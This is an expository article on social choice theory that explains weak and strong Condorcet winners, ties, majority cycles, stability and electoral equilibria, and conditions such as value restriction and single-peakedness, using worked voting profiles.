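# Weak Condorcet winners: options that no majority defeats

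## Majority comparisons, ties and the two kinds of Condorcet winner

A weak Condorcet winner is an option that wins or ties every pairwise majority vote, in which voters choose between it and one other option. A strong Condorcet winner wins every such vote. Both concepts belong to social choice theory, which studies how a group can turn its members' preferences into one decision. They are named after the Marquis de Condorcet, the French philosopher who proposed in 1785 to judge candidates by head-to-head votes. The options can also be things other than candidates, such as tax rates or plans that assign interns to jobs.

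Without ties, the two kinds of Condorcet winner would be the same. Ties occur especially in small bodies with an even number of members and where voters are indifferent between options, and theorists disagree about what a winner must do when they occur. Some accept any option that no majority would replace with another. Others also require it to defeat at least one rival. A third group would choose from the uncovered set, which always has at least one member and, roughly, excludes an option if some other option defeats both it and everything it defeats. Comparing these views requires careful definitions of defeating, tying and winning.

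### Voting on two options at a time

Each voter ranks the options from best to worst and may rank some equally. A profile is the list of all voters' rankings. We write n(x,y) for the number of voters who prefer x to y. Option x defeats y when n(x,y) > n(y,x). If the two numbers are equal, x and y tie. A voter who is indifferent between x and y adds to neither number.

A theorem that Kenneth May proved in 1952 supports deciding this way when there are only two options. Simple majority rule is the only rule that meets four conditions, which Miller (2015) sets out in *Complexities of Majority Voting*. The rule must treat all voters alike (anonymity) and both options alike (neutrality). A single changed vote must break any tie, and a switch in favour of an option must never hurt it. Grossi (2021), in *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory*, combines the last two conditions into one: if an option is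 among the winners and some voter then moves it up, it must win alone.

These conditions also explain why ties are hard to eliminate. If four voters split two against two, a rule that treats the voters alike and the options alike cannot choose between the options. Committees do break such ties, but Miller points out that they give up some of this equal treatment to do it. Keeping the status quo after a tied vote favours one option, while giving the chair a casting vote favours one voter.

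With three or more options a different trouble appears, and it needs no ties at all. Take three voters with these rankings:

- voter 1: x > y > z
- voter 2: y > z > x
- voter 3: z > x > y

Each cell below gives the votes for the option in the row, then the votes for the option in the column.

| | against x | against y | against z |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | – | 2–1 | 1–2 |
| y | 1–2 | – | 2–1 |
| z | 2–1 | 1–2 | – |

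So x defeats y, y defeats z, and z defeats x, which is Condorcet's cycle. Whichever option the group picks, two of the three voters prefer the same alternative to it. Each voter's ranking is consistent. The cycle arises because a different pair of voters forms the majority in each comparison: voters 1 and 3 put x above y, voters 1 and 2 put y above z, and voters 2 and 3 put z above x.

A Condorcet winner can exist even when some of the options form a cycle. Miller gives a variant in which a fourth option, v, is second in all three rankings, giving x > v > y > z, y > v > z > x and z > v > x > y. The cycle among x, y and z remains, but v defeats each of them by two votes to one, even though no voter ranks it first.

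### The definitions, and what follows from them

Barberà and Bossert (2023), in *Intermediate Condorcet Winners and Losers*, state the two definitions as inequalities on these vote counts. An option x is a strong Condorcet winner if

n(x,y) > n(y,x) for every other option y,

and a weak Condorcet winner if

n(x,y) ≥ n(y,x) for every other option y.

The second inequality fails for some y exactly when y defeats x, so a weak Condorcet winner is the same as an undefeated option. Every strong Condorcet winner is also a weak one, because "greater than" implies "at least as great as".

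A profile has at most one strong Condorcet winner. If x and y both qualified, each would have to defeat the other, so n(x,y) would be both larger and smaller than n(y,x).

The same reasoning also shows that if a strong Condorcet winner exists, it is the only undefeated option. Let x be the strong winner and y any other option. Then x defeats y, so y is not undefeated. A group that always chooses an undefeated option when one exists will therefore choose the strong winner whenever there is one. The weaker definition can identify additional winners only when no option defeats every other.

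If several options are undefeated, they all tie one another. For any two of them, x and y, n(x,y) ≥ n(y,x) because x is undefeated, and n(y,x) ≥ n(x,y) because y is undefeated, so the counts are equal. Any number of options can be undefeated at once. Barberà and Bossert make every option undefeated by giving half of the voters one ranking and the other half its reverse, so every comparison is a tie. If the number of voters is odd, they give the remaining voter no preferences.

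An option can be the only undefeated one without being a strong winner, because it may tie a rival that loses to some third option. For example, suppose that two of four voters rank x > z > y, one ranks y > x > z, and one ranks z > y > x. Then x defeats z by three votes to one, z defeats y by three votes to one, and x and y tie at two votes each. Only x is undefeated, but it is not a strong winner because it does not defeat y.

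If the number of voters is odd and no voter is indifferent between any two options, an option is a weak Condorcet winner if and only if it is a strong one. Under these conditions, each voter takes a side in every comparison, so n(x,y) + n(y,x) equals the total number of voters. Since that total is odd, n(x,y) and n(y,x) cannot be equal, and no two options tie. A weak Condorcet winner therefore wins every comparison, which makes it a strong one. Both conditions are needed to rule out ties. Three voters can produce a tie if one of them is indifferent, and four voters can produce one even if none is indifferent.

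### Two profiles

Two examples from Barberà and Bossert show how differently an undefeated option can fare against its rivals. Both examples have four options, x, y, z and w, and no indifferent voters.

The smaller example has only two voters:

- voter 1: x > z > y > w
- voter 2: y > x > z > w

| | against x | against y | against z | against w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | – | 1–1 | 2–0 | 2–0 |
| y | 1–1 | – | 1–1 | 2–0 |
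| z | 0–2 | 1–1 | – | 2–0 |
| w | 0–2 | 0–2 | 0–2 | – |

The undefeated options are x and y. Since neither defeats the other, they tie, so there is no strong Condorcet winner. Option x defeats two rivals, while y defeats only w.

In the row for y, option y ties both x and z, yet both voters prefer x to z. Ties are therefore not transitive, as equality is, and two options can each tie a third even when every voter prefers one of them to the other. A tie means only that equal numbers of voters favour each option. The voters on each side can differ from one comparison to the next, or they can be the same voters with different reasons.

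The larger example has six voters:

- voters 1 and 2: x > y > z > w
- voter 3: x > z > w > y
- voter 4: z > w > y > x
- voters 5 and 6: w > y > z > x

| | against x | against y | against z | against w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | – | 3–3 | 3–3 | 3–3 |
| y | 3–3 | – | 4–2 | 2–4 |
| z | 3–3 | 2–4 | – | 4–2 |
| w | 3–3 | 4–2 | 2–4 | – |

Half the voters rank x first and the other half rank it last, so x ties with every other option. The other three options form a cycle: y defeats z, z defeats w, and w defeats y. Since each of these three loses to another, x is the only undefeated option, even though it defeats none of them.

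Voters 1 and 5 both prefer y to z but disagree about every other pair of options, so their votes on those pairs cancel. The same is true of voters 2 and 6. Voters 3 and 4 disagree about x, but both rank z above w and w above y. So y beats z by four votes to two, with only voters 3 and 4 against. Voters 3 and 4 decide the other two comparisons in the cycle, where z beats w and w beats y, also by four votes to two.

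This example has to contain a cycle. If x is the only undefeated option and defeats nothing, then every other option loses to some option other than x. A path that starts at one of these other options and always moves to one that defeats the current option must eventually repeat an option, because there are finitely many. A cycle needs at least three members, because two options cannot defeat each other, so x must have at least three rivals.

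Reversing every voter's ranking in the six-voter profile preserves the ties and reverses the cycle, so x is still the only undefeated option. *The Schulze Method of Voting* (2018) notes that an option can be the unique weak Condorcet winner both in a profile and in its reversal. This can't happen to a strong Condorcet winner, because it would lose every majority comparison after the reversal. In the six-voter profile, x is also a weak Condorcet loser, meaning an option that defeats no other, and it is disputed whether that should count against choosing it.

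### Tournaments, and where ties come from

For many purposes, it is enough to know which options defeat or tie which others. This information is called the majority relation. It can be drawn as a set of points, one for each option, with an arrow from x to y whenever x defeats y. If no two options tie, exactly one arrow joins each pair of points, and the drawing is called a tournament, like a league in which every team plays every other once and no match can end level. If ties are possible, it is called a weak tournament. *The Condorcet Principle for Multiwinner Elections* (2017) represents a tie by a pair of arrows, one in each direction. A weak Condorcet winner is then a point with an arrow to every other point, and a strong Condorcet winner also has no arrows pointing to it.

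David McGarvey proved in 1953 that some set of voters can produce each of these drawings. Miller explains the construction, which adds two voters for every defeat in the drawing. If x is to defeat y, one voter ranks x first, y second, and the remaining options in any order. The other ranks the remaining options first, in the reverse order, followed by x and then y. Both prefer x to y, but they disagree about every other pair, so they add two votes to x's side of that comparison and leave every other margin unchanged. For a tournament on m options, the construction uses m(m − 1) voters, or twelve for four options. Bergstrom (2022), in *When are there Condorcet winners despite "extremist" preferences*, relies on the same principle in a different setting, where two voters with opposite rankings cancel out.

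McGarvey's theorem concerns tournaments, but, as Miller notes, it extends to drawings with ties. The construction simply adds no voters for a pair that should tie. (If every pair should tie, two voters with opposite rankings are enough.) The majority relation of the six-voter profile contains three defeats and three ties, so the construction would also need six voters to produce it, two for each defeat. To show that some combination of defeats and ties is possible, it is therefore enough to draw it, without finding the voters.

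How much ties matter depends on the setting. Miller (2006), in *Alternate Definitions of the Covering Relation*, names three sources of them: voters who are indifferent, an even number of voters, and an infinite range of options. The third arises when theorists of elections treat policies as points on a map, as they often do, and suppose that each voter prefers points nearer to some favourite spot. Some points are then exactly the same distance from that spot, so indifference is unavoidable. With an odd number of voters this does little harm, because the points that tie a given policy form thin boundaries between the points that defeat it and the points it defeats. With an even number, ties can fill whole areas. With two voters, for instance, a policy ties every point that is closer than it is to one voter's favourite spot but farther from the other's.

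Much of the literature assumes that ties don't occur. Miller's introductory text assumes an odd number of voters who are never indifferent and never abstain, on the grounds that ties are very unlikely in large electorates and that small bodies usually have rules for breaking them. This is sensible for an introduction, but it removes the difference between weak and strong Condorcet winners, as the argument about odd numbers showed, and it fits badly with a four-person board.

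### Majorities of whom?

So far, comparisons have counted only the voters who prefer one option to the other. This is relative majority rule. Under absolute majority rule, an option defeats another only if more than half of all voters, including those who are indifferent, prefer it. In Miller's example, three of seven voters prefer x to y, two prefer y to x, and two are indifferent. Under relative majority rule, x defeats y by three votes to two. Under absolute majority rule, x and y tie because neither has the four votes it needs.

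Absolute majority suits theorists who think of voting as a game between coalitions, because a coalition of more than half the voters can decide the outcome whatever the other voters do. According to Miller, relative majority is more common in social choice theory and in actual practice. The two give the same result whenever no voter is indifferent.

When some voters are indifferent, switching to absolute majority can remove defeats but not add them. An option that more than half of all voters prefer to its rival must have more supporters than the rival, but an option can have more supporters without having more than half of all voters, as in the case of the seven voters. Having fewer defeats makes it easier for an option to be undefeated and harder for it to defeat every other option, so the class of weak winners can only grow and the class of strong winners can only shrink.

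Gabrielle Demange's quasi-Condorcet winners, which she introduced in 1983 and Barberà and Bossert describe, are also defined by shares of the whole electorate. An option x is a weak quasi-Condorcet winner if, for every other option y, at most half of all voters prefer y to x, and a strong one if fewer than half do. The weak quasi-Condorcet winners are the options that are undefeated under absolute majority rule. They include every option that is undefeated in the ordinary sense. If n(y,x) is no larger than n(x,y), it is at most half the number of voters, because the two together cannot exceed that number. If no voter is indifferent, the quasi-winners and the ordinary Condorcet winners are the same options.

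Barberà and Bossert object that, when voters can be indifferent, Demange's notion may admit further options even if a strong Condorcet winner exists, including an option that loses to every other. Miller's seven voters illustrate this if x and y are the only options. Option x is the strong Condorcet winner, and y loses to it. But only three of the seven voters prefer x to y, which is less than half, so x and y are both strong quasi-Condorcet winners. That seems hard to accept as a general account of who deserves to win. Barberà and Bossert still do not reject the notion altogether, because it is useful in the spatial models for which Demange designed it.

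### One name, several meanings

Definitions vary between papers, so readers have to check them each time. In *Single-Winner Voting on Matchings*, a study of votes on ways of pairing things up, Boehmer and Dierking (2026) use "strong" and "weak" as Barberà and Bossert do and, like them, leave indifferent voters out of the count. Miller uses "Condorcet winner" only for an option that defeats every other. Bergstrom uses it for any undefeated option, and calls an option that defeats all the others a "strict" Condorcet winner. In *Condorcet winners on median spaces*, Buechel (2013) first describes a Condorcet winner as an option that wins against any other, but then defines it formally with an inequality that permits ties. In *On Weak Condorcet Winners*, Ayllón (2013) uses "weak Condorcet winner" for an option that, for each rival, at least half of the voters find at least as good as that rival.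 This is equivalent to Demange's weak quasi-Condorcet winner, because at least half find x at least as good as y exactly when at most half prefer y.

Felsenthal and Tideman (2014), in *Weak Condorcet winner(s) revisited*, depart from the usual definition in another way. They define a weak Condorcet winner as an option that no majority ranks below any other and that is not a strong Condorcet winner, whereas the usual definition counts strong winners as weak winners too. Since a strong winner is always the only undefeated option, every profile then falls into exactly one of three groups: it has a strong winner, it has one or more weak winners, or every option loses to another. This classification is useful for studying how a voting rule behaves when no strong winner exists.

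If the definition of a weak winner excludes strong winners, the requirement to elect a weak winner whenever one exists doesn't apply to profiles with a strong winner, so those profiles need a separate requirement. Under the inclusive definition, one requirement covers both cases. A rule that always elects an undefeated option when one exists must elect the strong winner when there is one, because every other option is defeated.

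From here on, "weak Condorcet winner" and "undefeated option" mean the same thing, and every strong Condorcet winner is also a weak one. Relative majority determines defeats and ties, so x defeats y in the seven-voter example.

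## The case that being undefeated is enough

Someone with two equally good job offers, both better than the rest, can reasonably take either. *Arrow's Theorem*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes choosing from a group's ranking in the same way, by taking the best option or, if several tie for first place, one of those. Those who think being undefeated is enough apply this standard to majority votes. They add that an undefeated option is stable, since no majority would replace it, and that a candidate who adopts one as a platform cannot lose a two-way race.

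Their view also continues what majority rule already does with two options, which is to select whichever are undefeated. It selects the option with three votes after a vote of three to one, and both options after a vote of two to two, which leaves the group a tie to break. A group that would accept only a strong winner would have nothing to choose after the tied vote. Osborne (2025), in *Models in Political Economy*, accordingly treats selecting the options that beat or tie every other as a natural extension of majority rule to larger sets. Osborne calls any such option a Condorcet winner, as does the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*.

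### Best options, and options with nothing better

An option can be called good enough to choose in two senses. It is optimal if it is at least as good as every other option, and maximal if no other option is better. Sen (2016) argues in *Reason and Justice* that an option can be maximal without being optimal. In Sen's example, a man called Ashraf can prevent only one of two attacks. One would destroy the ancient city of Nineveh without killing anyone, and the other would kill a thousand people elsewhere. Even after thinking about it as hard as anyone could, Ashraf may be unable to judge either rescue at least as good as the other. Both rescues are then maximal, because neither is worse than the other, but neither is optimal.

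Majority voting leaves no such gaps. Of the two numbers n(x,y) and n(y,x), one is always at least as large as the other, so every pair of options gets a result. Write xPy if x defeats y, and xRy if x defeats or ties y. Duggan (2011), in *Uncovered Sets*, calls these two relations dual, which means that

xRy holds exactly when yPx does not.

Duggan then defines the undominated set of P as the options x for which there is no y with yPx, and the dominant set of R as the options x for which xRy holds for every other y. The two sets are the same, because by duality xRy holds exactly when yPx does not. So "nothing defeats x" and "x defeats or ties everything" mean the same thing, as was already clear from the vote counts.

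The proof replaces one statement with an equivalent one for each rival y, so it works even when the majority relation contains cycles. Completeness is enough to make maximal options optimal, although Sen also mentions transitivity when describing conditions under which this holds. Transitivity matters instead for whether any undefeated option exists.

Sen's book *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970) defines the "choice set" as the options that are at least as good as every other available option. If "at least as good as" means "defeats or ties", the choice set consists of the undefeated options. On this reading, the weak Condorcet winners are the best options by the standard of majority voting.

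Duality also lets us describe a strong winner, which defeats every other option, as an option that no other defeats or ties. Insisting on a strong winner therefore means insisting on an option that has no equal. People don't usually ask for this in their own choices; a shopper who finds two equally good loaves, for example, buys one of them.

It is less clear that a tied vote means two options are equally good. In the two-voter example above, y tied with both x and z, although both voters preferred x to z. If y were exactly as good as each of them, x and z would be equally good too, which both voters deny. A tie may be better understood as the absence of a majority verdict, in which case an undefeated option may be only maximal.

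Sen's main argument is that being undefeated is still enough. A person can finish all the reasoning a decision allows and be left with two options, neither better than the other. It is then reasonable to take either one, but not an option that is worse than both. Sen gives the example of Buridan's ass, the donkey in the old story that starved between two haystacks because it could not tell which was better. Choosing either haystack would have been reasonable, since both were better than starving.

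This answer supports the view however one understands ties. If tied options are equally good, an undefeated option is optimal. If a tie leaves open how the options compare, an undefeated option is maximal, and choosing a maximal option is reasonable. But Sen is discussing one person's ethical judgments, so the argument extends to majorities only if majority comparisons can stand in for the group's judgments about what is better. Someone who rejects that assumption will not be persuaded, but would have as little reason to care about strong winners.

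### Options that no majority would replace

The argument from stability concerns only whether a decision would last if people were free to reopen it, not whether the majority's choice is good. Duggan describes a maximal option as stable because no group has both the power and the inclination to overturn it.

A group wants to replace x with y if all its members prefer y. Under relative majority rule, it can do so if it outnumbers the voters who prefer x. Such a group exists exactly when n(y,x) > n(x,y), that is, when y defeats x. The core is the set of options that no group both wants to replace and can replace with another option, so under relative majority rule it is the set of undefeated options. If y only ties x, the supporters of y want the change but can't make it, because equally many voters prefer x.

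Suppose that a club's board has four members and must set the yearly fee at 40, 50 or 60 pounds. Their rankings are:

- member 1: 50 > 40 > 60
- member 2: 50 > 60 > 40
- members 3 and 4: 40 > 50 > 60

The fees of 40 and 50 tie at two votes each. A fee of 60 loses to 40 by three votes to one and to 50 by four to none. The core therefore contains 40 and 50.

If the fee is now 40 and a motion needs more votes for it than against it, the fee will stay at 40. Members 1 and 2 can propose 50, but the motion will fail on a two-to-two vote. A fee of 50 would also stay, because members 3 and 4 could not outvote members 1 and 2 to lower it. A fee of 60 would not last, because a motion for either 40 or 50 would pass, and the fee would then stay at that level. So the core consists of the fees that the board would keep once it had adopted them. Which of them it reaches may depend on the starting fee and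 on who makes the first proposal.

This stability depends partly on what the board does with tied votes. If it keeps the status quo, both 40 and 50 are secure. If the chair has a casting vote and member 1 is the chair, a motion to raise the fee from 40 to 50 will pass, so only 50 is secure. If member 3 is the chair, only 40 is secure. Miller mentions a third method, flipping a coin. A motion to move from either tied fee to the other then has an even chance of passing, and the fee could go up and down for as long as members kept proposing changes.

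A strong winner has the advantage of being secure under all these methods, since it never faces a tied vote. Defenders of undefeated options can therefore claim only that no majority would overturn such an option, since a tie-breaking procedure might. Still, a fee of 60 is insecure under every one of these methods, so whether an option is defeated matters to stability however the board breaks ties.

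### Platforms that cannot lose

Undefeated options also have a special place in elections between two candidates. Suppose that each candidate chooses a platform from the available options without knowing what the other will choose. Voters then support the platform they prefer, and those who are indifferent abstain. The candidates care only about the result. Duggan gives the payoff to a candidate who chooses x against an opponent who chooses y as

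Π(x,y) = +1 if x defeats y, −1 if y defeats x, and 0 otherwise.

The opponent's payoff is the negative of this number, so the game is zero-sum. Osborne's version has no numerical payoffs and assumes only that candidates prefer winning to tying and tying to losing. The results below are the same in both versions.

For the club's three fees, the payoffs to the candidate who chooses the row are:

| | against 40 | against 50 | against 60 |
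|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| 50 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| 60 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

A platform guarantees at least a draw if and only if its row contains no −1, which means that no option defeats it. No platform can guarantee more than a draw, because the opponent can always choose the same one. An undefeated platform therefore gives a candidate the best guarantee that the game allows.

Osborne proves that a pair of platforms (x,y) is a pure-strategy Nash equilibrium if and only if x and y are both undefeated. In such an equilibrium, each candidate picks one platform instead of choosing at random, and neither could do better by changing platform while the other stays put.

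To prove the first direction, suppose that (x,y) is an equilibrium. Each candidate could copy the other's platform and get 0, so neither gets less than 0. Their payoffs add up to 0, so each gets exactly 0 and the election is a tie. If some option z defeated y, the first candidate could switch to z and get +1, so (x,y) would not be an equilibrium. Therefore y is undefeated, and the same reasoning about the second candidate shows that x is too.

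For the other direction, suppose that x and y are both undefeated. Neither defeats the other, so each candidate gets 0. A candidate who switches still faces an undefeated platform and cannot get more than 0, so (x,y) is an equilibrium.

A pure-strategy equilibrium therefore exists exactly when some option is undefeated. If x is undefeated, both candidates can choose it, and (x,x) is an equilibrium. If no option is undefeated, at least one candidate always has a reason to switch, unless the candidates choose at random.

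With a strong winner, the equilibrium is also unique. Both platforms in an equilibrium must be undefeated, and the strong winner is the only undefeated option, so both candidates must choose it. When undefeated options tie, there can be several equilibria, and the candidates need not adopt the same platform. The club's election has four equilibria, because each candidate can choose a fee of 40 or 50, and in two of them the candidates offer different fees.

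(A unique equilibrium doesn't imply a strong winner. In the earlier four-voter example, where x defeats z, z defeats y, and x ties y, the only equilibrium is for both candidates to choose x.)

Osborne also considers candidates who announce their platforms in turn. If every option loses to another, the second candidate can always pick one that defeats the first candidate's choice. If some option is undefeated, the first candidate can choose it, and the second can do no better than tie. The second candidate's platform may itself lose to another option. In the four-voter example, the first candidate would choose x and the second could reply with y, which ties x but loses to z, since no candidate is left to choose z.

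These results give candidates a reason to choose undefeated platforms, but a weaker one than they have for choosing a strong winner. Osborne shows that a strong winner is an optimal platform whatever the opponent does. It beats every other platform, and if the opponent also chooses it, it ties where any other platform would lose. An undefeated platform never loses, but it may not be the best reply to an opponent's mistake. In the four-voter example, a candidate who expects the opponent to choose y would do better with z, which wins, than with x, which only ties.

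One undefeated platform can be a worse choice than another. In the two-voter example, x and y were both undefeated and did equally well against x, y and w, but x beat z while y only tied with it. A candidate therefore never does worse with x than with y, and sometimes does better. Both candidates choosing y is still an equilibrium, because a candidate who expects the other to choose y cannot gain by switching. The equilibrium argument therefore gives candidates a good reason to avoid defeated platforms, but it does not make all undefeated platforms equally attractive.

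### Several winners and no mandate

Anyone who counts every undefeated option as a winner must accept that there can be more than one. In an evenly divided group, every option may be undefeated, in which case the criterion rules out none of them.

They also give up the claim that the chosen option has majority support against each rival. If the club's board keeps the fee at 40, it can't tell members 1 and 2 that more people wanted 40 than 50. Those members may fairly ask why they should be the ones to give way.

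The usual reply is that when there is no strong winner, every option fails to defeat at least one rival, so no choice would have a mandate against all the others. If the group chooses a defeated option, a majority prefers some other option. If it chooses an undefeated one, at least as many voters oppose a switch to any given alternative as support it. Members 1 and 2 can complain about a fee of 40, but members 3 and 4 could complain just as strongly about a fee of 50.

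A subtler problem arises when an option drops out. Osborne discusses Nash independence, the condition that removing options the group did not choose leaves its choice unchanged. Osborne proves that, for profiles with a strong winner and no indifferent voters, choosing the strong winner is the only rule that satisfies this condition, treats all voters and all options alike, and responds positively when a chosen option gains support.

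Ties break this agreement. If z drops out of the four-voter example, x and y remain and tie, so both are undefeated. The choice grows from x alone to x and y, although z was not among the chosen options. Any rule that picks only undefeated options and follows majority rule with two options will violate the condition here. The violation seems fairly mild, since x remains an acceptable choice throughout. Only the loss to z counted against y, and without z, no majority prefers anything to y.

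Holders of this view reply that if several options are undefeated, a tie-break can choose among them. Osborne's definition of a rule allows for this by letting a rule select a set of options. The group then uses a casting vote, a coin or the status quo to pick one. It could also use a more informative tie-break, such as the number of rivals each option defeats, which would favour x over y in the two-voter example. Any equal treatment that the tie-break gives up is lost only in the choice among undefeated options.

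The reply works only if the tie-break comes last. Suppose the four voters in the example above form a committee whose chair, the voter who ranks y > x > z, breaks every tied comparison as it arises. The chair's casting vote turns the tie between x and y into a victory for y. Now y defeats x, x defeats z, and z defeats y, and this cycle leaves the committee with no undefeated option. If the committee had looked for undefeated options before breaking any ties, it would have found x and needed no casting vote.

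## When an undefeated option is guaranteed to exist

In the committee just described, the chair's casting vote turned a tie into a defeat, which completed a cycle. With finitely many options, only a cycle can leave a group without an undefeated option, but a single tie can leave it without a strong winner. The weak criterion is therefore easier to meet, and how much easier depends on the number of voters, the number of options and how the voters' preferences are related.

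### Cycles are the only obstacle

The majority relation is acyclic if no chain of defeats returns to its starting point. For a finite set of options, the relation is acyclic if and only if every non-empty subset contains an option that no other member defeats.

To prove one direction, suppose there is a cycle in which x₁ defeats x₂, x₂ defeats x₃, and so on until xₖ defeats x₁. Each of these options loses to another, so the subset containing only them has no undefeated option.

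For the other direction, suppose some subset has no undefeated member. Each option in it then loses to another member, so a path that moves from each option to one that defeats it never has to stop. Because the subset is finite, the path must repeat an option and so contain a cycle, as in the argument about the six-voter profile.

The proof needs a finite set of options. If the options are the whole numbers and every voter prefers larger numbers to smaller ones, there is no cycle, but every number loses to the next.

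The theorem also covers every subset. This matters because the full set can have an undefeated option even when other options form a cycle. In the six-voter profile, for example, x tied with three options that formed a cycle. Elkind, Lackner and Peters (2022), in *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice*, give a similar profile with two undefeated options and a cycle among the other three. If the undefeated options drop out of either profile, every remaining option loses to another. This can't happen when the majority relation is acyclic, whichever options drop out.

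### Acyclic is less than transitive

An acyclic majority relation need not rank the options consistently. As before, xPy means that x defeats y, and xRy means that x defeats or ties y. If R is transitive, the majority relation ranks all the options from best to worst, perhaps with ties, as a single voter might. Requiring only P to be transitive, so that x defeats z whenever x defeats y and y defeats z, is a weaker condition, and requiring only acyclicity is weaker still.

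P can be transitive even when R is not. In an example from Elkind and colleagues, two voters rank b > a > c and two rank c > b > a. All four prefer b to a, and the other two comparisons are ties. P is transitive because there is only one defeat. R is not transitive because a ties c and c ties b, yet a loses to b.

The second is the earlier example in which x defeats z, z defeats y, and x ties y. Here even P is not transitive, since x does not defeat y. But the defeats form no cycle, so every subset has an undefeated option.

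Without ties, the three requirements are the same. If x defeats y and y defeats z in a tournament without cycles, then x must defeat z, because otherwise z would defeat x and complete a cycle. A tournament without cycles therefore ranks all its options, and the top one is a strong Condorcet winner.

### Conditions on three options at a time

One way to prevent cycles is to limit how much voters' rankings can differ. *A Possibility Theorem on Majority Decisions* (Sen, 1966) introduced a condition called value restriction, which is more general than several earlier conditions. When no voter is indifferent, it requires that every three options include one that no voter ranks first among the three, or one that no voter ranks second, or one that no voter ranks last.

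Value restriction makes P transitive, whether the number of voters is odd or even. The proof adapts one that Elkind and colleagues give for odd numbers. Suppose that x defeats y and y defeats z, but x does not defeat z. Then:

- more than half of the voters prefer x to y
- more than half prefer y to z
- at least half prefer z to x

Any two of these groups have more members between them than there are voters, so they share at least one voter. A voter in the first two groups ranks x > y > z, a voter in the last two groups ranks y > z > x, and a voter in the first and last groups ranks z > x > y. In these three rankings, which produce Condorcet's cycle, each option comes first once, second once and last once, so value restriction fails.

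A transitive P cannot contain a cycle, because an option in the cycle would then defeat itself. Value restriction therefore guarantees an undefeated option in every subset. With an odd number of voters and no indifference, there are no ties, so R is transitive as well. Mintz-Woo (2009), in *"A Possibility Theorem on Majority Decisions" by Amartya K. Sen*, gives the version for voters who may be indifferent, which requires that for every three options, the number of "concerned" voters (those not indifferent among all three) is odd.

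Sen and Pattanaik (1969), in *Necessary and sufficient conditions for rational choice under majority decision*, completed the analysis for voters who may be indifferent. They used three conditions on a set of three options:

- **Value restriction:** the concerned voters all agree that some particular option is not best, or all agree that it is not worst, or all agree that it is not in the middle.
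- **Limited agreement:** for some pair x and y among the three, every voter finds x at least as good as y.
- **Extremal restriction:** if any voter prefers x to y and y to z, then every voter who prefers z to x also prefers z to y and y to x. This must hold whichever option plays each part.

If every three options meet at least one of these conditions, every finite subset has an undefeated option. R is transitive only if every three options meet extremal restriction.

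Limited agreement, for example, rules out cycles. If everyone finds x at least as good as y, then anyone who prefers y to z also prefers x to z, and anyone who prefers z to x also prefers z to y. So if y defeats z, x also defeats z, which makes a cycle in which x defeats y, y defeats z and z defeats x impossible. The opposite cycle is also impossible, because y would have to defeat x, and nobody prefers y to x.

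The profile with two voters who rank b > a > c and two who rank c > b > a meets the first two conditions, since nobody ranks b last and everyone prefers b to a. It fails extremal restriction because some voters prefer b to a and a to c, but those who prefer c to b do not prefer a to b. That is why the profile has undefeated options but no consistent majority ranking.

These conditions are necessary only as conditions on which rankings voters may hold, not on how many voters hold each one. If the permitted rankings violate all three conditions, some distribution of voters across those rankings will produce a cycle, but others may not. The four-voter example with x, y and z contains all three rankings of a Condorcet cycle, yet x is undefeated because two voters share one of the rankings.

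### Black's theorem with an even number of voters

The best-known preferences that satisfy value restriction are single-peaked. Duncan Black, a Scottish economist, studied them in 1948. The options, such as tax rates, lie on a line, and each voter likes them less the further they are from their favourite on either side. No voter ranks the middle of any three options last, so value restriction holds. The following result also assumes that no voter is indifferent between any two options.

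Suppose there are 2m voters, and let L and R be the middle two of their favourites, or peaks, the mth and the (m + 1)th from the left. The undefeated options are exactly those from L to R, inclusive.

To see that each of these is undefeated, take an option x from L to R, inclusive, and a rival to its left. At least m voters have peaks at R or further right. Moving from x to the rival takes them further from their peaks, so they prefer x. They are at least half of the voters, so the rival cannot defeat x. The same argument works for a rival to the right of x, using the m voters whose peaks are at L or further left.

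Every other option is defeated. L defeats any option to its left, because the voter whose peak is L and the m voters after that one in the list all prefer L. These m + 1 voters are a majority. In the same way, R defeats every option to its right.

If the two middle peaks, L and R, coincide, that option defeats every other option and is a strong winner. Otherwise, L and R are both undefeated, so there is no strong winner, because a strong winner would be the only undefeated option. With an odd number of voters, there is a single middle peak, and it is always a strong winner.

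This example adapts one from Elkind and colleagues. Six housemates are choosing a thermostat setting from 17 to 21 degrees. Two have their peaks at 17, one at 18, two at 20 and one at 21. The middle peaks are 18 and 20, so 18, 19 and 20 are undefeated, although 19 is nobody's favourite.

The setting of 19 may not defeat anything either. The housemates' full rankings could be:

- voters 1 and 2: 17 > 18 > 19 > 20 > 21
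- voter 3: 18 > 17 > 19 > 20 > 21
- voters 4 and 5: 20 > 21 > 19 > 18 > 17
- voter 6: 21 > 20 > 19 > 18 > 17

Voters 1 to 3 prefer both lower settings to 19, and voters 4 to 6 prefer both higher settings to it. So 19 ties each of the other four settings by three votes to three. By contrast, 18 defeats 17 by four votes to two, and 20 defeats 21 by five to one. A compromise between two equal camps can be undefeated without defeating any other option.

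The guarantee depends on everyone's preferences fitting the same line. *Computational Aspects of Nearly Single-Peaked Electorates* (2012) shows that profiles only one step away from being single-peaked can lack an undefeated option. Condorcet's cycle, for example, has no undefeated option, but removing any one of its three voters leaves two rankings that fit on a line.

### Four voters and three options

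When four voters rank three options without indifference, at least one option is always undefeated. If every option lost to another, the three would form a cycle in which x defeats y, y defeats z, and z defeats x. Each defeat would take at least three votes, since two votes give only a tie, so the cycle would need at least nine pairwise preferences. But no voter can rank x above y, y above z, and z above x, so each voter supplies at most two of these preferences. Four voters therefore supply at most eight, and the cycle cannot occur.

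A second proof doesn't use cycles. With four voters and three options, at least two voters have the same favourite. Those two will never vote to replace it, so no rival can get more than two of the four votes against it.

Neither proof guarantees a strong winner. In the four-voter example, two voters rank x > z > y, one ranks y > x > z and one ranks z > y > x. This example has no strong winner because x ties y. Elkind and colleagues use this profile, with different labels, to show how easily a group can lose its undefeated option. If one of the x > z > y voters leaves, x defeats z, z defeats y and y defeats x, each by two votes to one.

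The guarantee can also fail when some voters are indifferent. If a fourth voter who is indifferent among all the options joins Condorcet's three, each option in the cycle still loses to another by two votes to one, so no option is undefeated.

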